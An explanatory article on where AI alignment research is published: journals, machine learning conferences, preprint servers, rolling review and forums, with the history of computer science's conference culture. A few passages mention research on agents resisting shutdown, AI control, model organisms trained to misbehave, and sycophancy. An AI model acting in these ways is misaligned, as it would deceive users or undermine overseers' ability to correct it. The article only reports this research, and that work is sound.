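# Journals and rolling review in AI alignment and safety research

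## What is a journal, and what is rolling review?

AI safety is research on preventing harm from AI systems, including accidents, misuse and loss of human control. Alignment is the part of AI safety aimed at making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Most of this research appears as preprints (papers that authors put online before or without peer review), conference papers and web posts, and a small part appears in journals. In peer review, other researchers, called reviewers or referees, assess a manuscript before an editor or committee decides whether to accept it.

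Alignment papers have little in common. The senior editorial board of the Alignment journal, a new journal for the field, includes Vanessa Kosoy, who looks for mathematical guarantees that an artificial agent is safe, and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, whose subjects include teams of people and machines and society's oversight of machine learning. Other alignment work belongs to philosophy, politics or neuroscience. No single type of journal fits the whole field, because a proof needs a referee who will check it line by line, while a policy argument needs one who knows how governments work.

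### A manuscript at a journal

A 30-page manuscript might present a method for detecting false answers from a language model, half of it experiments and half proofs. Its authors can send it to a journal on any day of the year.

*Understanding the publication process*, a guide from the non-profit publisher PLOS, describes two checks before peer review. A technical editor looks for problems such as missing ethics statements and blurry figures. Then an editor who knows the subject decides whether the paper is worth sending to reviewers. A rejection at this point is called a desk rejection, and it is common. According to *Transparent publishing*, a page from the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, editors there reject "a significant fraction" of first-time submissions without peer review. Some fall outside the journal's scope. Others describe a specific application of AI without offering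 AI researchers new methods or insights, which could be a problem for a safety paper that only tests one company's product.

If the manuscript is not rejected at this stage, an editor recruits reviewers. Many journals use the term "action editor" for the person who recruits a manuscript's reviewers and then decides on it or recommends a decision. Artificial Intelligence Journal's *About the Reviewing Process*, an older account of practice at another long-established AI journal, gives three reviews as the norm and two as the exception. Editors there asked for reports within six to eight weeks, but the wait could be a good deal longer because recruiting reviewers takes time and some reviewers are late.

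The editor reads the reports and accepts the paper, rejects it or asks for a revision. Suppose one reviewer of the imaginary manuscript finds a gap in a proof and another wants the experiments run on a second model. The authors address both requests, write a letter answering each point, and resubmit the paper for a second round. JAIR asks authors who resubmit a paper for its old submission number and previous editor's name, so that the same editor and reviewers can handle it where possible. There may be a third round. The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) observed in a 2022 paper on reviewing that journals generally don't guarantee an end date, because chasing the last few late reviews takes more effort than they want to give.

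NISO/ALPSP (2006), a working group of the US National Information Standards Organization and a publishers' association, gave standard names to the stages of a paper's text. The version that authors first submit is the "author's original". On acceptance it becomes the "accepted manuscript". Copy-editing and typesetting produce proofs, and the last of these becomes the "version of record", which the publisher formally and exclusively declares fit for publication. Many websites may host copies, but there is only one version of record, and if someone later finds an error, the publisher issues a corrected one.

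### The same manuscript at a conference

Machine learning researchers send most of their papers to conferences, which have fixed submission deadlines. The 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) set a paper deadline of 28 January and ruled out extensions under any circumstances. ICML also automatically rejects any submission whose main body exceeds eight pages. If a 30-page manuscript were cut to fit, its main experiments would probably stay in the body and its proofs would move to an appendix. Appendices can be any length, but reviewers choose whether to read them, which is a serious drawback for a paper whose whole contribution is a proof.

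Most ICML reviewers also have their own papers under review. With some exceptions, at least one qualified author of each paper must serve as a reviewer, and ICML may desk-reject the papers of people who review late or badly. In 2026, reviewing ran from 12 February to 12 March. Reviewers score soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4, give an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and state how confident they are. An area chair oversees each paper's reviews and summarizes them in a meta-review.

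Authors can then reply briefly to the reviewers. At ICML in 2026, authors wrote a rebuttal, the reviewer followed up, and the authors gave a final response, each in at most 5,000 characters. They could not upload a revised paper. Decisions were due on 30 April, 92 days after the submission deadline, and ICML either accepted or rejected each paper, with no option to revise and resubmit it for the same conference. Accepted authors could use an extra page and make the changes that reviewers had suggested, though ICML did not require them to. Rejected authors had to start again elsewhere or wait for the next ICML deadline, which Huang, Mairal and colleagues give as 22 January 2027 in *New Peer Review Policies for ICML 2027*.

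Conferences differ in how much they let authors respond to reviewers. In 2026, the Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) gave authors a single page for their rebuttal, with no replies to individual reviewers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) lets authors revise the paper itself during the discussion and raises the page limit from nine to ten to make room for new results. This resembles a journal's revision round but lasts only two weeks. In the current cycle, ICLR scheduled the discussion for 5 to 18 November 2026 and decisions for 16 December. An experiment that takes a month to run will not be finished in time, and reviewers may ignore changes that depart significantly from the original paper.

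### The same manuscript on a preprint server

Preprints are older than the web. Physicists used to mail paper copies of manuscripts around the world before peer review, according to Scientific American. Today researchers upload them to arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, mathematics and computer science. Volunteer moderators there check that a submission is a scholarly article in the right subject area, but nobody checks the proofs. If the submission looks acceptable, the moderator does nothing and the paper goes up, according to arXiv's page *Volunteer Moderators*. *Moderating principles* (2022), by the arXiv moderator for computational linguistics, states that "the role of a preprint repository is open distribution, not vetting."

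Survey articles and position papers in computer science are now one large exception. Singh (2025) reports that arXiv tightened its rules on 31 October 2025 and now posts them only with proof that a journal or conference has accepted them after peer review. Much alignment writing falls into these two categories, so it must now pass peer review before it can appear in arXiv's computer science section.

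For other papers, a preprint usually accompanies formal publication. ICML and ICLR both let authors post a preprint during review, but authors may not submit the same work to two conferences, or to a conference and a journal, at the same time.

| | Journal | Machine learning conference | Preprint server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | None | Fixed date, usually once a year | None |
| Length limit | Varies; AI journals take full-length articles | About 8 or 9 pages, plus appendices that reviewers may skip | No fixed page limit |
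| Rounds of revision | One or more, with fresh review | None before the decision at ICML; two weeks of changes at ICLR | None required; authors can post new versions |
| Who reviews | Two or three people whom the editor invites | About three people, many of them authors of other submissions | Nobody; moderators check form and subject |
| What becomes public | Traditionally the final article alone | Accepted papers, and at some conferences the reviews | The manuscript, usually within days |
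| Archival status | Archival | Archival if accepted | Not archival |

An archival publication is the permanent, citable version of a work, which its authors normally may not publish again elsewhere. They can still publish a work this way after posting it as a preprint or presenting it at a workshop without published proceedings. ICLR uses "archival" in two senses. It treats a rejected paper as non-archival, so its authors may submit it to another venue, but it also calls all submissions "archival for scientific purposes", meaning that nobody can delete them. The rule against publishing twice also leaves room for extended versions of conference papers. JAIR, for example, asks authors whether any part of a paper has already appeared and, if so, how the new one differs.

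When a preprint, a conference version and perhaps a journal article of the same paper all circulate, readers can easily cite a text that no reviewer saw. NISO (2024) noted, as it set out to revise its definitions, that the growth of preprints had made the idea of a single version of record less relevant.

### Rolling review

Rolling review accepts submissions all year or in frequent cycles, instead of depending on one conference's yearly deadline. Taken literally, this definition covers every ordinary journal. The term caught on in computer science because researchers there had planned their working year around conference deadlines, and some wanted an alternative that was still fast.

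Rolling review comes in two forms. In the first, a journal makes its own acceptance decisions. The main example in machine learning is *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), which opened in 2022. TMLR assigns each paper to an action editor when it arrives, works on a timetable of weeks, and publishes the papers it accepts.

The other form is a shared pool of reviewers that publishes nothing. As ACL Rolling Review's *A centralized reviewing service for ACL conferences* explains, authors collect reviews and a meta-review, can revise in a later cycle, and then "commit" the reviewed paper to a conference, which decides whether to accept it. The imaginary manuscript could get excellent reviews there and still be unpublished until a conference accepted it.

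Splitting review from decision is meant to avoid wasted work. When a conference rejects a paper and the authors send it to another, new reviewers start from scratch. If the reviews travel with the paper, the second conference can use them. The ACL acknowledged in 2022 that reviews written to serve any conference are often less useful to the people deciding for a particular one. Some authors also liked getting new reviewers, since it gave them another chance if they had been unlucky with the first ones. The pool let them request new reviewers.

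### Who knows whose name

In single-blind review, the reviewers know who wrote the paper, but the authors do not know who reviewed it. In double-blind review, neither side knows who the other is. NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023) replaces "blind" with "anonymized" and adds a triple-anonymized version, in which the deciding editor does not see the names either. Machine learning conferences have mostly kept "blind".

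"Open review" is a looser term. It can mean that authors and reviewers know each other's names, or that the reviews are public. NISO's standard treats these separately because a journal can have one without the other. Its example of a traditional journal is single anonymized and publishes nothing about the review. ICLR uses double-blind review, but anyone can read the reviews as soon as they are released, and outsiders can add comments under their own names. After the decisions, ICLR publishes the authors' names for every submission, including rejected ones. It argues that this is fair because people who ask others to spend time on their paper should be willing to put their names to it, whatever the outcome. ICML keeps submissions private during review, then publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names, alongside the version first submitted, so readers can see what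 changed in review.

Preprints make double-blind review harder to maintain, because a reviewer can often identify a paper's authors with one search. ICML does not count posting a preprint as a breach of anonymity, but it asks reviewers not to look for the authors.

People disagree about how confidential peer review should be, and the plans for the Alignment journal present both sides. Confidential review makes for more honest conversation and protects reviewers, especially junior ones, from reprisals. But it also lets lazy reviewers avoid consequences and prevents readers from following the disagreement. Some recent evidence supports the worry about reprisals. ICLR (2026) reported that during the discussion period for its 2026 conference, someone exploited the software behind the review site and released the identities of authors, reviewers and area chairs for a large share of submissions.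 Reports of threats, harassment and attempted collusion followed immediately, and reviewers felt pressure to change their scores.

### Special issues and fees

A special issue is a set of journal articles on one theme. Guest editors, usually specialists from outside the journal's regular staff, typically propose the theme, put out a call for papers with a deadline and choose the reviewers. A special issue can allow papers on a young subject to appear in a journal whose own editors do not know the subject well. This opportunity is temporary, though, and a lot depends on the choice of guest editors.

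Journals also differ in who pays. A subscription journal charges readers or their libraries. An open-access journal lets anyone read for free, usually under a licence that also permits reuse, and many such journals charge the authors instead. According to the Alignment journal, the usual fee is $1,000 to $5,000 per article, which is a lot for an independent researcher without a grant. In "diamond" open access, a society, university or donor covers the costs, so neither readers nor authors pay. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) charges authors nothing, according to its entry in Sherpa's database of publishers' policies, and since May 2023 it has released its articles under CC BY, a licence that allows any reuse with credit to the authors. Machine learning conference proceedings are generally free to read, but authors still pay something. ICML requires at least one author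 of each paper to register for the virtual conference, even if nobody travels to present it.

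## Why does computer science publish at conferences?

Machine learning inherited the practice of publishing at conferences from computer science, where they have been the dominant outlet since the early 1980s. In most fields, a conference talk is a preview and the later journal article is the main publication. In a May 2009 editorial, *Conferences vs. Journals in Computing Research*, Moshe Vardi wrote that he knew of no other scientific community that treated conferences as the main place to publish.

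In *Conferences, Community, and Technology*, Jonathan Grudin, a Microsoft researcher who had edited a journal, attributes American computer science's shift from journals to conferences largely to cheap printing. He doubts the usual explanation, that computing moves too fast for journals, because physics and neuroscience also move fast and kept their journals, as did computer scientists in Europe and Asia.

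### Cheap proceedings

Before the 1980s, organizers who wanted printed papers ready for a conference had to pay for typesetting or paste figures onto typewritten pages. By the early 1980s most computer scientists had word processors and decent printers, so authors could do most of the production work. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society that ran many of the major conferences, then printed far more copies of the proceedings than attendees needed, marketed the surplus to libraries, and sold copies cheaply by mail for years. This made conference papers permanent and easy to get, which had been the original purpose of journals.

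Once conference papers were preserved, conferences had reasons to be more selective. Libraries preferred thin volumes, and authors wanted to make a good impression. Computer science professors also had to persuade colleagues in other departments that a conference paper deserved credit, and a low acceptance rate helped. CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction, grew out of a 1982 meeting that accepted 45% of its submissions. CHI's median acceptance rate was 27% over its first 13 years and 22% over the next 13.

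Then it became harder to turn a conference paper into a journal article. In the 1980s the ACM and the IEEE, an engineering society, let authors republish conference papers in journals, sometimes nearly word for word. As proceedings became archival, both societies started to discourage this as self-plagiarism, and editors demanded more and more new material. Authors who had published their best results at a selective conference often had too little left for a journal article.

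Professional societies in Europe and Asia did not sell cheap proceedings, so researchers there still needed a journal article if they wanted people to find their work later. Grudin rests much of the case on this contrast. The explanation is plausible, but Grudin argues for it rather than measuring it. Most of the detail comes from human-computer interaction, so the explanation may fit machine learning less well.

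### The 1999 memo

Promotion committees were slower to accept conference publication. Many kept to the rule that "publish" meant "publish in journals", which hurt computer scientists whose best work was in proceedings. In August 1999 the Computing Research Association (CRA), a North American body for computing departments and laboratories, approved a memo in which David Patterson, Lawrence Snyder and Jeffrey Ullman told universities to stop relying on that rule.

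In the Computing Research Association's *Evaluating Computer Scientists and Engineers For Promotion and Tenure*, Patterson, Snyder and Ullman gave three reasons for preferring conferences, "at least for experimentalists". A conference paper reached print in 7 months, while a journal article took one to two years. Researchers could present a conference paper to their peers in person. Conference papers also got four or five reviews, compared with two or three for journal papers. The figures came from a 1994 report on academic careers in experimental computer science. Patterson, Snyder and Ullman conceded that conferences had tight page limits and left little time for polishing, but concluded that "in those dimensions that count most, conferences are superior." They treated theorists separately because theorists had long extended their conference papers into journal articles and so gave traditional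 tenure committees less trouble.

The memo expressed caution about judging researchers by counts, whether of conference papers or journal papers. It noted that good venues publish unimportant papers and that download figures can mislead, and it recommended that committees rely on letters from people who knew the candidate's work, including any software or chips. The Computing Research Association (CRA) has kept to this position. *Best Practices in Evaluating Scholarship in Hiring, Tenure, and Promotion* (Wright, 2015) announced a second memo, which asked departments to separate quality from quantity. The CRA's *Unique Considerations for Evaluating Computing Researchers* (2025) adds datasets, benchmarks and "early dissemination" to the forms of output that committees should recognize.

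Still, Vardi credited the 1999 memo with making conferences legitimate as the primary way to publish, and he thought their lead over journals had grown in the following decade.

### The argument over going back

Vardi was editor-in-chief of *Communications of the ACM*, the society's magazine, and asked in the 2009 editorial whether the system was worth fixing. Program committees, the groups of researchers who select a conference's papers, work under extreme time pressure, and Vardi's main complaint was that their reviews fall short of careful refereeing. In theory, a paper is refereed carefully later, when it is submitted to a journal, but only a small fraction of conference papers ever are. Vardi also did not accept that conferences were needed for speed. Physicists already had preprints, and the journal *Science* typically decided on a paper in two months, faster than a conference cycle.

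Lance Fortnow, a theoretical computer scientist, went further in the same magazine that August, arguing that it was time for the field to "grow up" and publish as other mature disciplines do. As Halpern and Parkes (2011) summarize his case in *Journals For Certification, Conferences For Rapid Dissemination*, deadlines push researchers towards hurried and unadventurous work, and the field needs so many conferences to hold all its papers that none brings everybody together. Fortnow's remedy was to hold conferences less often, accept every reasonable paper for presentation and publish no proceedings.

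One reader, Jano van Hemert, replied that the journals would have to grow up first, since most of them took at least a year to accept or reject a paper. Vardi largely agreed in a March 2010 follow-up, *Revisiting the Publication Culture in Computing Research*, though he had many anecdotes and no comparative data. But the editors and referees who delay journal papers also meet conference deadlines, and Vardi thought they were slower with journals because they took them less seriously. If he was right, the delays help sustain that attitude, because they give authors a good reason to keep preferring conferences.

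Defenders of conferences also cited their selectivity. *Roots of publication delay*, a letter answering Vardi, notes that the top conferences by then had lower acceptance rates and more citations than the corresponding journals, and that tenure committees from other fields accepted them for this reason. This explains the conferences' prestige, but it is a weaker defence of their reviewing, because a conference can reject three-quarters of its submissions without checking any of them carefully.

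Boaz Barak, also a theorist, gave the fullest defence of conference publishing in *Computer Science Should Stay Young* (2016). Barak finds that a talk conveys the main ideas of a result better than the paper does, and thinks that putting conferences first has made computer scientists better speakers. Conferences also distribute power more widely, because their committees change at nearly every edition and often include junior researchers. Journal boards are older and more stable, and can keep out good work that does not appeal to them. Deadlines also save effort. As an editor of the *Journal of the ACM*, Barak had to chase reviewers for every submission. At that pace, the papers Barak handled in six months as program chair of FOCS, a theory conference, would have taken decades.

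Barak conceded to critics that, while conferences are good at picking out work that many people will want to hear about, journals are better at establishing that a paper is correct and complete. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which of these jobs deserves more prestige. The gap in checking for correctness is large for papers built on proofs. Halpern and Parkes observed that conference reviewers rarely check proofs as thoroughly as journal reviewers do, and current rules still allow this. The Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading theory conference, requires full proofs and sets no page limit for 2027, but according to its call for papers, the committee will read beyond the first twelve pages only at its discretion.

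### Journals with conferences attached

Some communities have tried to get both kinds of review from one system, and database researchers went furthest. By 2011, their Very Large Data Bases (VLDB) conference accepted papers only through a journal, the *Proceedings of the VLDB Endowment* (PVLDB). As Halpern and Parkes describe, authors could submit at any time of year, and the journal guaranteed reviews within two months. Reviewers could ask for a revision and see the paper again, and an editor checked the final version. If the journal accepted a paper by a set date, its authors could present it at the next conference.

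This removes two of the main complaints about conferences, the single deadline and the lack of a real revision round, and keeps the meeting. Page limits remained, and were tight enough that PVLDB let authors publish an extended version in another journal. Computer graphics had a looser arrangement, in which the journal *ACM Transactions on Graphics* published all the technical papers from the SIGGRAPH conference after one of the original reviewers had checked the changes. The journal also let authors present its ordinary articles at the conference. Barak preferred a third model, in which a journal automatically takes papers from certain conferences and starts at the revision stage. The conference's reviewers have already judged whether the work is interesting, so the journal's referees can concentrate on whether it is correct.

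Halpern and Parkes also wanted stronger journals because publishing at conferences can make it harder to publish in other fields' journals, which matters for any subject that spans several disciplines. Journals outside computer science are often reluctant to take work that has already appeared in proceedings. Some leading biology journals turned away papers from computational biology conferences. A few conferences dealt with this by reviewing the full paper and printing only a one-page abstract.

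They also thought that researchers could start respected journals without a publisher's support, and gave JAIR as an example. Something similar happened in machine learning in 2001, when editors of the journal *Machine Learning* left it to back the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR), which was free to read online. JMLR became a leading journal, but the field still sent most of its papers to conferences.

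### Submissions since 2020

The 2009 debate was about conferences that were small by current standards. NeurIPS, one of the three largest machine learning conferences along with ICML and ICLR, received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 valid ones in 2025. Its main track accepted 5,290 of these, or 24.5%, according to NeurIPS's *Reflections on the 2025 Review Process from the Program Committee Chairs*. ICLR 2026 received 19,525 valid submissions and accepted 5,355, or 27.4% of a total that includes withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Among papers that got a decision, the acceptance rate was 39%. ICML 2026 was larger still, with more than 24,000 papers and 17,000 reviewers, according to Dudík's *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026).

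In *Explaining the New Policies*, STOC's program committee puts submissions to ICLR 2027 at 60,000, three times the previous year's total. Submissions to two theory conferences also rose in a year, by 50% at SODA and 66% at ITCS. The committee blames AI tools, which now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding the problem or the surrounding area. It expects more mediocre papers, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their own results.

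STOC had received about 800 submissions for each of its 2025 and 2026 editions. For 2027 its committee of 99 people voted for a set of experimental rules:

- No one may be an author of more than five submissions.
- Authors' names are visible to reviewers, and every submission is public. The committee hopes this will discourage unfinished drafts. Public papers also let reviewers use AI tools without breaching confidentiality.
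- Each paper needs a video of 20 to 30 minutes in which at least one author appears and explains the work. Authors may use AI to prepare the slides, but they have to give the talk themselves.
- Authors and reviewers may both use language models, provided they disclose it.

STOC's committee treats a paper without a video as withdrawn. Reviewers don't have to watch the videos, but the instructions allow them to reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

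Before the deadline, the committee guessed that STOC would receive 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, or perhaps many more without rules to slow the growth. STOC's public list has 1,665. The rules may have kept out some papers, but they did not stop submissions from doubling. A limit of five papers per author mainly restrains the few who would have submitted a large batch, and does not affect newcomers with one paper each.

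### Would journals relieve the load?

Barak answered that if researchers write *X* papers a year and are willing to spend *Y* hours in total reviewing them, each paper gets *Y*/*X* hours on average, wherever it is submitted. He had never heard a reviewer complain that conference schedules kept them from refereeing more. Moving papers to journals would therefore leave the same researchers with the same number of papers to review.

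This is right as far as it goes, but *Y* is not fixed. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that submissions to the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence roughly doubled, to nearly 29,000, while its program committee tripled to 28,000 people. Conferences can keep pace for a while by recruiting reviewers on this scale, but they cannot find experienced ones as quickly. The NeurIPS chairs had to appoint more self-nominated area chairs, many of them new to the job, and warned that recruiting at this scale makes decisions noisier. They also found that even experienced reviewers may struggle with new topics whose expert communities are still forming.

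The formula also leaves out how those hours are spent. Suppose a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions and rejected authors keep trying elsewhere with the same odds. The average paper then needs four submissions, and at three reviews each, twelve people read it from scratch. This is only an illustration, since real odds vary a great deal between papers and some authors give up. If a journal instead asks for changes and sends the revision back to the same three reviewers, they already know the paper and can concentrate on what changed. Journals could therefore get more checking out of the same *Y*, provided they ask for revisions instead of rejecting most papers. Passing reviews on to the next journal also helps. When Joseph Halpern edited the *Journal of the ACM*, researchers whose paper was rejected could ask for its reviews to be forwarded in this way.

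Journal editors can also write to authors about a problem found late in review and wait for a reply. In 2025 some NeurIPS authors asked why they could not respond when an area chair raised a problem that no reviewer had mentioned. The chairs replied that allowing such responses fairly would add weeks to the timetable and derail planning for the conference.

But journals have no deadline to make reviewers work faster, and accepting submissions all year does not keep their number down. In June 2026 TMLR announced annual limits on submissions per author because its submissions were growing so fast. Halpern and Parkes had suggested asking for labour or money in exchange for review. They cited an economics journal that made authors either promise two prompt reviews or pay $350, with a $200 penalty for lateness. Such a rule ties *Y* directly to *X*, which neither a journal nor a conference does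 by itself.

AI could increase reviewers' capacity as well as the number of papers, though the early evidence is modest. At ICML 2026, Dudík compared reviewers who were allowed limited use of language models with reviewers who were banned from using them. The first group wrote reviews 5.5 to 7% longer, but the policies made almost no difference to scores or decisions. In a survey, 22.5% of the reviewers under the ban admitted to using a model, so the comparison probably understates any effect the tools have.

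Recent proposals would take anywhere from a little to nearly all of the reviewing away from conferences. NeurIPS now lets authors present papers that journals have already reviewed, and NeurIPS (2026) lists 88 of them for this December, 64 from TMLR, 16 from JMLR and 8 from the *Annals of Statistics*. By comparison, its main track accepted 5,290 papers the year before. Hiemstra (2026), reacting to ICLR's 60,000 submissions, suggested that conferences should only invite speakers and that all the papers could go online. This would eliminate the reviewing load and could make room for underrepresented researchers. But organizers would still have to decide whom to invite, and without reviews they might choose people they had already heard of.

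In *Technology, Conferences and Community* (2011), Grudin doubted that the field could return to journals, and little has happened since to contradict him. American departments had come to rely on conference papers in hiring and promotion, so an author who switched to journals when others did not would be at a disadvantage.

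## Why do alignment researchers seldom use journals?

Computer scientists mostly publish at conferences, and alignment researchers picked up the habit from them. But a lot of alignment research appears only on web forums, company websites and preprint servers, partly for reasons specific to the subject.

### How much safety research is in journals?

No published count gives a precise figure for the share of alignment research in journals. The closest is *AI safety* (Juric, Sandic and Brcic, 2020), which covers AI safety in a very broad sense. Its search of Scopus, Web of Science and Google Scholar covered work published from 1985 to 2019. Journal articles made up 39.89% of the results and conference papers 47.71%.

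The share for alignment is probably much lower, because Juric and colleagues included research on privacy, fairness and explaining the output of ordinary machine learning systems. The journals with the most technical papers were general ones, led by *Expert Systems with Applications* (249) and *IEEE Access* (237). Common keywords included fuzzy systems and genetic algorithms, older techniques that have little to do with aligning language models. Juric and colleagues also warned that much interesting work appeared only in preprints, blogs and blog comments, which made researchers more likely to reinvent each other's ideas.

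Peer-reviewed research seems to become scarcer as the subject gets closer to alignment. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) selected 383 mainly peer-reviewed papers and sorted them by the risk they addressed. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, and the smallest with undesirable behaviour, which includes work on whether an AI agent would let people correct it. The search method partly explains this, because "robust" was one of its three safety terms. The search also ended in November 2023 and left out web forums.

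Newer counts are larger, but they don't show how many safety papers appear in journals. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *AI safety*, a set of publication statistics, lists 11,829 articles with an American author from 2019 to 2024. That was 21% of the world's articles, which implies a total of about 56,000, but the statistics don't separate journals from conferences. Two other counts cover only conferences. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 safety papers among the 69,290 that ten conferences accepted from 2020 to 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* found 2,328 among 55,794 papers from ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS between 2019 and 2026.

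Two other projects concentrated on alignment and closely related fields. *Researching Alignment Research* (2022) collected 2,138 texts from the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, and 707 from arXiv. It has no category for journals, though some of the arXiv papers may also have been published in one. Riedel and Deibel's 2020 database of research on the safety of "transformative" AI does separate journal articles. It covers nearly all formal publications by 17 organizations since 2016, about 360 items, but they charted the types of publication for each organization without giving an overall share. Their count of technical papers from all organizations fell from 92 in 2019 to 82 in 2020. With web posts included, the count rose over the same period, although they had collected the posts haphazardly.

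These figures are consistent with journals publishing a good deal of safety research in the broad sense but very little alignment research, though nobody has properly measured how much alignment research they publish.

### A forum instead of a journal

The team behind LessWrong, a discussion site, opened the Alignment Forum on 29 October 2018 as a new hub for technical alignment research. In *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum* (Habryka, 2018), the team wrote that two decades earlier they might have invested heavily in a journal or a conference, but that an online forum now offered much faster and more comprehensive forms of peer review. They hoped the field would develop its standards and methods there.

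The Forum's *Welcome & FAQ!* repeated the argument in 2021 and listed the advantages: authors can publish immediately, many readers can rate the work, and anyone can link to it. By then several hundred researchers had contributed about 2,000 posts and 9,000 comments.

A forum also accepts work that a journal could not. According to the FAQ, researchers are welcome to post any thought they would bring up with a colleague in the lab or at a workshop. Much alignment research starts this way because people still disagree about what the problem is and which concepts would help. Some researchers expand their notes into a post so that readers will find the gaps, then use the replies to revise it. A journal referee needs a finished argument, so by the time the work is ready for a journal, the author may already have had the most useful feedback.

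Posting online also reaches the readers most alignment authors want. In a 2022 survey of 22 alignment researchers, about half said they communicated their research mainly through the Alignment Forum. The organizers announced the survey in a web post, which probably attracted forum users, so the true share may be lower. Some groups have their own sites. Anthropic's interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside neural networks, publish on Transformer Circuits. A former member of the team, commenting on a database of safety papers, pointed out that the web versions contain many results missing from the arXiv copies.

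The founders' claim about peer review is weaker than their claim about speed. Votes show that readers liked a post, but a reader can vote for a theorem without checking the proof. Nobody has to read a post on an unfashionable subject, whereas a journal editor who sends such a paper out for review has to find someone to read it.

Some authors object to academic publishing itself. *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database of nearly 4,000 papers that a former quantitative trader, new to the field, built using Anthropic's Claude models. The author concluded that most of the papers were not substantive, and that the vast majority came from people playing an academic game in which novel papers bring citations and citations bring good jobs. This is one person's impression, and the complaint covers academic papers in general, including conference papers. But it shows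 why a journal's approval might carry little weight with readers who care mainly about preventing a catastrophe.

The Forum has gatekeepers too. In 2021 only 50 to 100 members could post there directly, and according to its FAQ, working on alignment professionally was not enough to qualify someone for membership. Everyone else could submit a post for review. The post appeared on LessWrong in the meantime, and if it was rejected, its author got at least one sentence of explanation. Authors who prefer the Forum to journals may therefore object less to gatekeeping itself than to having people from outside the field do it.

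### Reviewers who know the literature

The founders of the Alignment journal wanted to fix this problem, and they criticized every existing type of venue:

- Traditional journals can publish alignment work in anything from mathematics to politics, but their editors and reviewers often don't know the alignment literature or the problems that motivate it. The founders also called these journals slow, expensive and conservative.
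- Machine learning conferences publish some strong alignment research, but overvalue short-term gains in what AI systems can do, at the expense of long-term understanding. Their reviewers are rushed and poorly motivated, and often come from too narrow a range of fields.
- Workshops sometimes attract very good work, but they filter it poorly, cost a lot to attend and give authors no formal publication to put on a CV.
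- Preprints, company reports and forum posts are extremely fast. A few get deep scrutiny, but most never get a careful expert review, and institutions give little credit to the experts who do comment.

The first criticism matters most here. Suppose an author proves something about when an AI agent would accept being switched off. A referee new to the question may ask why anyone would build an agent that resisted. The author then has to spend pages justifying the subject before anyone checks the proof. A referee who knows the literature can start with the assumptions, where a mistake is more likely.

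The founders had an obvious interest in finding fault with the alternatives, and they gave no figures. The conference counts partly support them. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* finds 657 papers on interpretability but only 27 on agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed agents. It finds nine on control, which aims to keep AI systems from doing harm even if they are misaligned, and five on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave so they can study them.

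These numbers are uncertain because a language model classified each paper from its title and abstract and gave it a single topic, so it could have filed a control paper under monitoring. Authors may also have submitted little work on these subjects. Safety's share of accepted papers at the three conferences rose from 0.3% in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, which is hard to reconcile with a general prejudice against safety work. The founders' criticism is more convincing for conceptual and theoretical work than for experiments on language models.

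There are no comparable counts for journals. The general journals at the top of Juric and colleagues' list would have plenty of referees for a paper on classifiers, but probably few for one on agent foundations.

### Credit at AI companies

University lecturers may need journal articles for promotion, but researchers at AI companies answer to managers who can see their work directly, and the companies can publish it on their own websites. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) treated those websites as a normal place to publish. It found 80 papers that either appeared there or had a first author who worked for one of the companies, excluding unpublished research and anything the companies shared in another form.

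Company staff still write conference papers. According to *How much of ML research is about AI safety?*, Google DeepMind researchers appear on 107 of the safety papers in its count, OpenAI's on 74 and Anthropic's on 51. But DeepMind led only 42 of its 107. Researchers at these companies often mentor or write with people elsewhere, many of whom presumably need a formal publication.

This fits the idea that company researchers gain little from journal credit but does not prove it, since they might choose conferences because their colleagues attend them. Some organizations also have reasons to avoid publishing at all. Juric and colleagues noted that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on alignment theory, had decided for security reasons not to publish most of its work.

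### Does research go out of date during review?

The most familiar complaint about journals is that they are too slow for a field whose subject keeps changing. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 compiled the database of safety papers. By August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) reported experiments with Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. If a company replaces its best model every three months, for example, a paper about that model that spends longer than three months in review will be out of date when it is published.

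| Outlet | Submission to decision | New models in that time |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Forum, for non-members | Up to 3 days | 0 |
| ICML 2026 | 92 days | 1 |
| Slow journal | 1 year | 4 |

Critics of computing journals complained about one-year waits around 2010, so that figure is not a current average. TMLR aims to decide in weeks. If a new model arrived every six months, a paper that waited a year would be two models behind.

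How much a publication delay matters depends on the claim. A theorem about all agents of a certain kind does not depend on which models are available. Riedel and Deibel mention "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper by Levinstein and Soares that was online by 2017 but not formally published until 2020. Its argument is about how a rational agent should choose, so the language models released in the meantime did not affect it.

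The effect of a training method is less secure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* tested whether AI agents could find ways to correct faults in other models, including sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. In one comparison, the agents achieved 29.4% of the possible improvement on sycophancy, but only 20.7% without a literature review. Removing their internet access made no detectable difference. Each condition was a single run, so the result was only suggestive. A year later, a stronger model might know the literature well enough not to need the review. The finding would still be useful, but someone would have to repeat the experiment before relying on it.

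Benchmark scores go out of date fastest. The same paper reports scores of 156 for Sonnet 5 and 158 for an early version of Opus 4.8 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of general ability. Most people look up a score to find out what current models can do, and after four releases these scores no longer serve that purpose, though they remain correct for those two models. The former trader made a related complaint about papers that treat results from models more than a year old as the current state of the field, but saw nothing wrong with research on small models in itself.

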